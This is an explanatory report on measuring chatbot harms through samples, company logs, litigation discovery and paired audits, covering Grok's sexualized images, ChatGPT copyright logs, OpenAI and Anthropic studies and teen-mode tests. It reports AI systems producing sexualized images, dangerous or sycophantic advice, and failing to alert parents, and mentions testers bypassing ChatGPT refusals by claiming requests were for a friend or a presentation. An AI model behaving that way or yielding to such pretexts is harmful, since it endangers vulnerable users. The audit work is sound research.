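The worst 5% is also not very rare, and a test of 901 prompts would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Abhishek and colleagues don't intend SHARP to estimate real-world rates of harm, and its scores can't replace a prevalence estimate. The scores are more useful for choosing between models when a buyer cares most about the worst answers.

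### Three million Grok images

In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualized images on X in 11 days. The chatbot's answers on X are public, so outsiders had a rare chance to sample real outputs at random. CCDH sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million and classified 12,995 (65%) as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the resulting estimate of 3,002,712. The sample also included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which CCDH scaled up to an estimated 23,338.

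The sample was easily large enough for the first figure. Sampling error is only about 1%, which gives an interval of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is based on just 101 hits, so its interval is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Both extrapolations also depend on the total of 4.6 million, and the intervals don't account for a miscount of that total.

Accounts of the labeling differ. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH used "AI-assisted classification", while SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that, according to a CCDH spokesperson, the sample was "manually reviewed". Both can be true if people checked labels that a model proposed. Whether people checked makes little difference to the 65% figure but a lot to the figure for children,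 because without checking, a false alarm rate of only 0.25% would account for about half of the 101 images.

The strongest criticism is that CCDH defined sexualized images too broadly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* advised some caution about the AI labeling and noted that CCDH counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so its total combines altered photos of real women with images of people who don't exist, and it doesn't show how many of the images were nonconsensual.

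Other researchers got very different percentages. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate for *The New York Times* by running 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checking a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a separate sample of more than 20,000 images, and its follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), measured the percentage again two weeks later.

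| Estimate | Dates | What counted | Share of images or image conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| AI Forensics | January 13 to 14 | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
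| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | A user asked for an intimate image of a real person and got it | 3% |

All five samples were large, so chance explains almost none of the difference between their results. Much of it comes from when the samples were taken. X limited image generation to paying users on about January 9 and five days later announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Differences in definition explain part of the rest, but no one measured the same images by two definitions, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 65% to 3% came from X's new rules. To find out, a regulator would have to apply one definition to random samples from before and after the rules changed.

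Fontana and colleagues could no longer open the images in 1,436 conversations, and X's moderators may have removed some of those images because they were abusive. If all 1,436 conversations had been cases, the rate would have been 5.8%. All of these estimates also leave out images that people made privately in Grok's app and on its website, where X's restrictions didn't apply. Only the company could draw a random sample of those private images.

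## What can company logs show about what users received?

Most chatbot conversations are private, like the images people made in Grok's app, and only the company has a full collection of them in its logs. But the company may not store everything that shaped an answer, and it may delete much of what it stores.

### What a complete record contains

Suppose again that a chatbot advises a user with a sudden, violent headache to lie down in a dark room. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs much more than the last question and the answer:

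| Part of the record | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The user's exact words | Whether the user mentioned how suddenly the pain began |
| The whole answer | Whether a warning followed the bad advice |
| Earlier turns | Whether the user had described a stiff neck ten messages before |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the operator had told the model to keep its answers short |
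| Memories the model received | Whether a note about migraines led to the reassurance |
| Retrieved web pages | Whether the model was repeating somebody else's mistake |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test |
| Filter actions | Whether the user saw this answer or a safety message in its place |

Stored memories change, so a company that keeps only the current list can't show whether the migraine note existed on the day of the headache. Someone must also be able to interpret the record. OpenAI has no documentation explaining every field in its ChatGPT logs, according to a court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers led by *The New York Times* that is suing the company for copyright infringement.

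Investigators need more of the record for some claims than for others. In *Concord*, the court told Anthropic not to separate outputs from their prompts, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. Prompts and outputs are enough to count requests for song lyrics, but not to show that users with a note about migraines get worse advice, because the note may not appear in either.

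### How records disappear

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs searchable for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them, according to the News Plaintiffs. After compression, only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it couldn't find every conversation mentioning *The New York Times* without first decompressing billions of them.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) records the company's objection that users ask for deletion and that privacy laws around the world provide for such requests. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

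Deletion can also bias the remaining logs. People probably delete conversations about suicide or illness more often than conversations about recipes. If users delete 40% of their conversations about suicide and 5% of all others (invented numbers), even a large random sample of the remaining logs will understate the share of conversations about suicide by over a third.

Removing names and other identifying details protects users, but it can also remove evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the first sample of logs it handed over, in December 2025. That is about 1,200 redactions per log, based on the figure of 15.4 million logs that Judge Wang used at a hearing, where she called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The News Plaintiffs complain that it still hides many of their names and web domains, which makes copied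 articles harder to find. In a study of medical advice, redaction might hide a user's age or pregnancy, which can determine whether an answer is safe or dangerous for that user.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them, which both sides call regurgitation. To find out how often this happens, the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 they asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. The publishers chose the conversations from a list of metadata.

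In October the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI could run search terms on the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. OpenAI argued that the publishers expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and on January 5, 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her order.

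One reason was specific to copyright. As The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains, Wang found that conversations without copied text also bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, because they can show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' work. On privacy, Stein thought Wang had balanced the interests adequately. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he relied on: the reduced sample size, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties use the logs.

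The whole sample also matters statistically, because search results alone wouldn't have let the publishers check what the search terms missed. They could still have calculated a rate if OpenAI had supplied the total number of conversations. Missed cases would be a much bigger problem for dangerous medical advice, because the same words, such as "it's probably a migraine", can be good advice for one user and could kill another, so search terms can't distinguish them.

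OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order. The News Plaintiffs disagree, and in July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the conversations they had chosen because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. These replacements make up about 8.7% of the sample, which the plaintiffs round up to 10%. They also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved web pages, where they expect a lot of copying.

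### What the sample contained

OpenAI used the sample anyway in its September 2026 request for judgment without a trial. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News papers to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. Some of the differences may reflect how many articles each publisher has. The lowest figure can't be a share of the 20 million conversations, because even one case in 20 million would be 0.000005%.

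With only 24 hits, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million by chance alone, which is still very low. The replaced conversations probably don't change the estimate much. Even if their originals had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the rate would be about 2.1 per million instead of 1.2.

A very low rate can still mean many cases. OpenAI had tens of billions of logs. If there were 40 billion, a rate of 1.2 per million would mean about 48,000 conversations with copied text. OpenAI emphasizes the rate to argue that people don't use ChatGPT to read old articles, and the rate is good evidence for that. A publisher seeking payment for each copy would care more about the total.

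OpenAI's count covers only verbatim copying, and the longest passages OpenAI mentions were 29 and 43 words long. The publishers also complain about close summaries and about answers based on articles that ChatGPT had just retrieved, so 0.00012% doesn't measure everything they object to.

### Logs from before the fix

In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI added a filter to block ChatGPT from regurgitating books and news articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as recently discovered. They appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million, that OpenAI staff assembled for internal tests of regurgitation.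 The News Plaintiffs say that the larger one existed by June 2023.

OpenAI objected that these logs were incomplete and unrepresentative. That objection is reasonable if the logs are used to estimate a rate for all ChatGPT conversations, since nobody sampled them at random for that purpose. The publishers say the logs also contain no conversations in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages. But even carefully sampled logs from after a filter was introduced can't show what ChatGPT did without it.

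Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's conversations took place before a fix and 90% after it, and that the failure rate fell from 50 per million to 1 per million. A random sample of all the conversations would give a rate of 5.9 per million. A sample from after the fix would give 1 per million, and the company could truthfully cite that figure. Neither figure describes the early users, who faced a rate of 50 per million. As in *Concord*, a simple random sample would also include few conversations from the early months, so an investigator has to sample them separately.

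Company logs can show what users received only if the early logs still exist. A company that deletes logs after 30 days may have nothing left from the relevant period by the time injured users find a lawyer. Preserving a random sample is a cheap precaution, and a federal judge in California has ordered Anthropic to do something close to this in a case about song lyrics. According to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026), half of the records must come from before January 28 and 250 million from between January 28 and March 24. Anthropic must also keep all records from the period that contain certain terms.

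The combination is sensible because the random records can support an estimate of a rate, and the search terms can catch rare cases that a random sample would probably miss. A failure that occurs once in a million records would appear about 250 times in each half, which gives a margin of error of ±12%. The analysis has to keep the two sets separate, because adding the search results to the random sample would inflate the estimated rate.

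### What companies have measured themselves

Companies can also study their logs without a court order. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, along with the results of a safety update to GPT-5. At the time, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Acceptable answers in OpenAI's difficult tests, before and after the update |
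|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

The first two columns of figures measure what users bring to ChatGPT. They don't show how ChatGPT answered, or that it made 1.2 million people suicidal. Some of those people may have received excellent advice. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can change the figures a lot.

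The last column does cover answers, but they come from test conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly. The failure rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower. Multiplying the updated model's 9% rate of unacceptable answers about suicide by the 1.2 million people a week who raised the subject gives about 108,000 people a week, which is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many received a bad answer. The clinicians who judged answers for OpenAI also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

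OpenAI estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory answers by about 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't publish the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.2 million people each received one answer a week in these conversations, 42,000 answers a week would still be unsatisfactory in the first case and 4,200 in the second. Publishing the starting rate would have given the public a prevalence estimate for a serious harm attributed to chatbots.

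A January 2026 Anthropic study of what the company calls disempowerment came closer to measuring what happens in conversations. It covered about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic used a Claude model to check whether the conversations could give users false beliefs about reality, lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. The model rated this potential as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

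These rates are per conversation, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's rates per weekly user. They also measure potential harm, so a conversation counts if Claude confirms a user's conspiracy theory, whether or not the user came to believe it more strongly. If the true rate is near 1 in 1,300, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations would inflate the count by more than half.

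Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favorably than other conversations. A company that relied on users' ratings to find harmful answers could therefore miss the ones in these conversations or even train its model to produce more of them.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups (a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR) study its logs without seeing them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the method. Each group wrote questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user, and Claude answered them for a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A tool called Anthropic Insights counted the answers to multiple-choice questions, clustered similar answers to the other questions and wrote a short description of each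 cluster. The researchers received the counts and descriptions.

Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and content that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't stop the groups from publishing unflattering findings. It redacted or removed clusters covering 3% to 4.3% of each group's conversations. It says it shared most descriptions of misuse and hid those explaining how users got around its safeguards. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

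The tool gives outsiders much more freedom than a company's own report does, but it is a poor way to measure rare harms. It drops clusters with too few users, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially to protect privacy. A dangerous answer that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear only about 25 times in each sample, so researchers might never see it. The samples also exclude business customers and anyone who uses Claude through the programming interface.

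Anthropic warns against treating cluster sizes as rates of harm. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem even when there was none. The instructions for describing clusters also favor naming harmful behavior, so an answer that merely agrees with the user may end up in a cluster labeled as sycophancy. To measure prevalence, Anthropic recommends multiple-choice classifiers with an option for "nothing notable". These would still need to be checked against human judgment, which the outside groups couldn't do for Claude users because they never saw the conversations. They could only test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

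### Running logged conversations again

A complete log also lets investigators replay logged inputs through the same model or a comparison model. For example, they could run the headache conversation 1,000 times through the original model, with the same memories and instructions. Three dangerous answers would mean the user was very unlucky, while 600 would mean the company had a predictable problem with users like this one.

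Investigators can run a logged conversation through a safer model to help estimate how much of the harm a better design would have prevented. But if the safer model asks a question in its second answer, the user's real third message no longer fits the conversation. This method therefore works best one answer at a time. For a delusion that develops over 500 messages, investigators would have to guess how the user would have responded to a different chatbot.

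Even for a single decision, the result can depend on the choice of comparison model. Algorithmic Diagnosis, another hypothetical case from the legal literature, involves diagnostic software instead of a chatbot. Suppose that 10,000 patients have a disease and a negligently designed program misses 2,000 of them. Two other programs, A and B, are equally accurate and would each have missed only 1,000. Here is what they find when someone replays the records of the 2,000 missed patients:

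| | Program B finds the disease | Program B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Program A finds the disease | 900 | 300 |
| Program A misses it | 300 | 500 |

Each program finds the disease in 1,200 of these patients but misses 200 patients whom the negligent program diagnosed correctly, so the net harm is 1,000 missed diagnoses whichever program a court uses. But the court's choice decides the claims of 600 patients. Programs trained on different data, or from different random starting points, can reach the same overall accuracy while making different mistakes, especially in borderline cases. The law only required the hospital to use an acceptable program, so neither A nor B is the right one.

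A court could run each patient's record through 20 acceptable programs instead. If 18 of them found the disease, the patient could argue that a lawful program would have had about a 90% chance of finding it. The two sides would then argue about which programs to include, since the hospital would want the least accurate ones that a court would accept. The results would still be better evidence than a single replay, and they would help the patients whose cases weren't borderline.

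### Who controls the evidence

Replay, classifiers and samples all require something that the company holds. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, argue that many plaintiffs therefore have to justify a request for evidence using facts contained in that evidence. For example, a user who requests logs to prove that dangerous answers are common may first have to show that they are common to get the logs.

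Cen and colleagues found that companies resist disclosure in two main ways. Some dispute that the other side needs the material, for instance by saying that published descriptions of a system are enough or that humans made the real decisions. State Farm made the second argument when Black homeowners accused it of treating their insurance claims with more suspicion, and the defendants in the RealPage suits argued much the same. Other companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or be technically difficult.

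Courts often accept these arguments. Cen and colleagues examined 24 criminal proceedings with disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. When a court did order access to a similar program, FST, an audit found that it left out some of the data, a step that the published description of its method didn't include and that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

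The ChatGPT case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check a company's claim that something is technically difficult. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it had no system for searching large sets of logs for particular content. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI's witness admitted in April 2026 that the company could search output logs. By their count, it took at least 14 motions and 11 hearings to reach that point. A family suing over one bad answer probably couldn't pay for that much litigation, as *The New York Times* can.

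Cen and colleagues list six things besides logs that companies have and their opponents usually lack: models, training data, documentation, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another, and they want judges to look for the least sensitive combination that would answer the question. To estimate how often users received dangerous advice, a court might have the company run an agreed classifier over its logs and let an independent doctor read a random sample on the company's premises, so that the plaintiffs wouldn't need copies of millions of conversations.

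The privacy concerns are serious. OpenAI pointed out that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money. Removing names doesn't always protect them, since a detailed account of a divorce in a small town can still identify someone. *The New York Times* itself claimed reporters' privilege over logs from ChatExplorer, its internal tool built on OpenAI's models. Judge Stein gave the users' interests less weight than those of people whose phones the government taps, because ChatGPT users had chosen to give OpenAI their messages. This reasoning seems sound but incomplete, since few of those users expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their messages.

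### One person's log

On December 3, 2026, a U.S. judge ordered the release of a single person's ChatGPT conversations. In February, that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, had killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to keep her logs sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley set their release for December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Corley found that OpenAI hadn't given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy and that much of the material was already public.

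For these plaintiffs, one user's log is more useful than a sample of 20 million logs. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. That user's conversations can show what she told ChatGPT, how it answered and whether its answers changed over the months. OpenAI banned her account in June 2025 and she then opened another, so the records may also help show what the company knew.

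A random sample is very unlikely to include such a history, just as the sample in *Concord* was unlikely to include one Anthropic founder's searches. Even if it did, nobody would connect the history to a shooting with the name removed. But her log can't show how many users received similar answers, and neither can the other individual tragedies in the suits against OpenAI.

### Conversations that users donate

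Users can also supply their own records. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate these files, which secures the volunteers' consent and doesn't require the company to agree to share its logs. They can ask donors what happened after a conversation, such as whether they went to the hospital, which company logs usually don't record. A donated file may leave out the hidden instructions and anything the user has deleted.

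The main weakness of donated conversations is that users decide whether to donate. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 has received a dangerous answer, and that these users are 50 times as likely as others to donate. Almost 5% of donors will then have received one, and a researcher who treated donors as typical users would overestimate the rate nearly fiftyfold. Researchers can also underestimate the rate if people with the most painful conversations don't want anyone to read them. WildChat collected its conversations by offering free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish them, and people who accept that offer may ask about different things than they would in private.

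Researchers can reduce the problem by inviting a random group of users before anyone knows which harm they will look for, and by paying all participants the same amount. If 60% agree, the other 40% may still differ from them, but the researchers can state how wrong the estimate could be. If 0.1% of the participants received a dangerous answer, the rate for everyone invited is 0.06% if no one who refused had received one, and 0.46% if 1% of them had.

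## What can outside testers show with their own prompts and accounts?

Testers without logs or volunteers can open accounts, type their own questions and record the answers. They know what they typed, and they can change one detail and ask again. But they aren't ordinary users, so it can be hard to tell whether anyone else would get the same answers.

### From apartments to algorithms

For decades, fair housing groups in the United States have run audit studies in which pairs of testers, one Black and one white, ask about the same apartment with similar incomes and stories. A single refusal may have an innocent explanation, but if agents offer white testers more apartments across hundreds of pairs, race is the likely reason.

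Economists adapted the method to hiring. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically white names got a callback 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for typically Black names. Because the names were random, the applicants' qualifications couldn't explain the gap.

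Researchers later applied the method to software. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) traces these tests to a proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues that auditors query a system repeatedly with varied inputs and compare how well it serves different groups. Auditors can do this without access to the system's internals, which outsiders rarely get.

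Housing testers can sometimes sue in their own right. In 1982 the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments, because the Fair Housing Act gives people a right to truthful information about housing. A tester who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot about invented symptoms has no obvious injury, so chatbot audits will mostly serve as evidence in other people's cases.

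### A paired test for a chatbot

Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit, apparently Scott Winters's, alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and didn't recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. A paired test could show whether religion made the difference, which one lawsuit can't do.

Suppose auditors write eight questions about symptoms that need emergency care. For each question they open two new accounts and toss a coin. The winning account gets a stored note that the user is a devout Christian, and the other gets a note of the same length about gardening. Each account asks its question 50 times, always in a new conversation, and the auditors delete each conversation so that it can't affect the next. The two accounts take turns, so a software update halfway through the test affects both. Doctors who don't know which account produced an answer then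 count the answers that fail to recommend emergency care (all the numbers are invented):

| Question | Failures in 50 answers, religious note | Failures in 50 answers, gardening note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Sudden headache | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Shortness of breath | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| Swollen, painful leg | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Numb arm | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Fever and stiff neck | 6 | 4 | +2 |
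| Black stools | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| Swollen throat | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Total | 73 of 400 (18%) | 39 of 400 (10%) | +34 |

A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the notes made no difference, each account would have given the same answers with either note, and the coin flips only decided which column the answers went into. Eight flips can land in 256 ways. For each of these outcomes, the auditors recalculate the total difference, swapping the two numbers in a row whenever that row's coin lands differently from the actual flip. Only four of the 256 outcomes give a gap of 34 or more in either direction, so the probability of a gap this large by chance is 4/256, or 1.6%.

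Asking each question 50 times makes the counts less noisy but can't make up for too few pairs. With only four pairs, the coin flips could land in 16 ways. Even if the account with the religious note did worse in every pair, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance, in either direction, would be 2/16, or 12.5%, and collecting 5,000 answers per account wouldn't lower it.

The test is good evidence of a disparity because both columns come from the same questions, so the auditors' choice of questions can't explain why one column is higher. But that choice strongly affects how high both columns are, so 18% isn't the rate at which Christian users get dangerous advice. With easier questions, the figure might have been 1%. The size of the gap also depends on the questions, and here it ranges from −2 to +16 percentage points. To estimate how many users the note harms, the auditors would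 need to know how many accounts have such a note and what those users ask.

### Pairs that differ in more than one way

Changing only one feature of a text is hard. Earlier researchers tested models for dialect bias by pairing tweets in African American English with online workers' "translations" into standard American English. Harvey and colleagues found that in more than 10% of these pairs, the original contained more swear words than the translation. The workers also had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. A model that responded worse to the originals might therefore have been reacting to profanity or informality.

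Harvey and colleagues tried to avoid this in an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported shoppers asking. A program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists rewrote the questions in five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The researchers also removed capitals and punctuation and added typos, producing 720 prompts. They typed every prompt into Amazon's mobile app from a new account and cleared the chat history each time. They didn't repeat prompts, because Rufus consistently gave the same response to the same prompt.

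Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. Leaving out the verb "is" caused much of the difficulty. When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When the dialect left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69%). The prompts were variations on a much smaller set of questions, so the uncertainty is greater than these counts suggest, but chance is still unlikely to explain such a large gap.

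Because the researchers judged whether answers were correct, they could show that some dialects got worse answers, not just different ones. But their result applies to text with certain grammatical features, and they warn against treating it as proof of bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans. Real speakers might write to a chatbot quite differently. Some of the program's "Chicano English" prompts were identical to the originals, and the researchers had to regenerate some Appalachian ones because too many changes had altered the meaning.

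They also built a copy of Rufus by giving GPT-4o-mini instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. A program could query the copy automatically, so they tested it with 1,620 prompts. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time about whether to express uncertainty. This is encouraging, but agreement can easily be that high if both systems are usually confident. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they couldn't use it to check the more important result about incorrect answers.

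### Testing the product that people use

Most audits of health advice use the API because a program can send it thousands of questions, but ChatGPT doesn't always answer the way the API does. To compare the two, Pu and colleagues collected 600 answers to 50 patients' questions in April 2026, and 126 more in August from ChatGPT Health, a health service inside ChatGPT.

With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT and the API often cited different sources. Two answers to the same question shared about 17% to 18% of their cited web pages when both came from the same interface, and 11% when one came from ChatGPT and the other from the API. An auditor who collected one answer from each might have attributed the whole difference to the interface, even though most of it also appeared between repeated runs on the same interface. An audit therefore needs repeated runs within each condition as well as a comparison between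 conditions.

ChatGPT Health isn't available through the API. It also didn't activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about somebody else's health. A parent asking about a sick child might therefore get a different service from an adult with the same symptoms. An auditor who used only the API couldn't detect this.

Pu and colleagues didn't assess whether any of the answers were dangerous, so their results don't show whether ChatGPT's advice is safer than the API's. They do show that an auditor who wants to make claims about ChatGPT should test at least some of the questions in ChatGPT. The researchers want regulators to make companies offer a programming interface that reproduces the consumer product, including its memories and connected medical records. Auditors could then run large tests on the product people use, without having to substitute the current API.

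### Adults posing as teenagers

A test account can also show whether a safety feature works as advertised. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens and promised, among other protections, to notify parents about dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families.

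The testers opened more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts linked to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert in these tests. Fowler (2026), who was on the team, describes longer conversations in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, another conversation lasted 30 minutes, and others lasted an hour. Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but the institute still rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

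A dozen accounts are enough to show that a feature usually fails, but far too few to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. If 13 independent accounts produce no alerts, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate is about 21%. That is good evidence that most similar conversations on new accounts don't trigger an alert. The rate could be higher for a teenager whose account contains months of troubling conversations, if OpenAI's system uses that history.

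The institute also reports that some protections got worse with the new teen mode. It is harder to show that the mode caused this by comparing tests from before and after its launch, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the tests. Testers could have isolated the mode's effect by opening teen and adult accounts on the same day and sending both the same prompts.

CCDH, the group that counted Grok's sexualized images, ran the earlier test that Florida cites in its lawsuit. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes three accounts for invented 13-year-olds, including Bridget, who is depressed. According to CommBox's *Fake friend*, researchers held conversations of up to two hours through such accounts and got around ChatGPT's refusals by claiming the answer was for a friend or a presentation. But the test's best-known figure, that 53% of responses (638 of 1,200) were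 harmful, came from prompts sent to the API, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would have given harmful answers to an account registered to a 13-year-old.

Auditors can also send the same request to different chatbots. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026 against the harms covered by Canada's proposed online safety law. In one comparison, Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Anthropic's Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between.

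About a third of the attacks ended with a chatbot producing or helping to produce harmful content. The testers were trying to get this content over long conversations, so the figure is a success rate for attackers. The comparison between products may be more useful in court. If one company's chatbot refuses a request that another's fulfills, the second company will find it harder to argue that no practical design could have prevented the harm.

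### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

In 2025 the High Court in London had to decide what test prompts can prove about real users. Getty Images licenses photographs and watermarks the unlicensed copies it displays online. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had been trained on some of those copies and sometimes produced images with a Getty or iStock watermark, often distorted. Getty sued for trade mark infringement, among other things.

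To meet the threshold for its trade mark claim in the High Court of Justice case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty had to show that each version of the model had probably generated at least one image with a Getty watermark and one with an iStock watermark in the United Kingdom. Getty didn't have to prove a rate, because Stability hadn't argued that a handful of watermarks would be too trivial to matter.

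Getty's testers used captions copied from Getty's website, captions that ChatGPT had reworded, prompts imitating the captions' style, and short prompts with the phrases "news photo" or "vector art". One of the copied captions was more than 60 words long. Stability objected that these prompts were contrived and that no ordinary user would paste in a long news caption.

Both sides' experts largely agreed on what Getty's experiments could show. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, called them a valid "proof of existence". Getty's expert, Professor Farid, accepted that the experiments couldn't measure the probability of a watermark, and both experts agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. Stability had run its own test with 1,000 prompts from real users and found no watermarks in 4,000 images from each of four versions. Professor Brox conceded that this test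 probably understated the frequency of watermarks.

Stability's test was also weak evidence because it found no watermarks in version 1.4, one of the four versions tested. Stability admitted that the group of models that included 1.4 produced watermarks to a "non-trivial" extent, so finding none in a newer model with the same test is little evidence that the newer model doesn't produce them. Getty's contrived prompts were better for comparing versions, because they produced watermarks in the older models and none in 2,600 attempts with the two newer ones.

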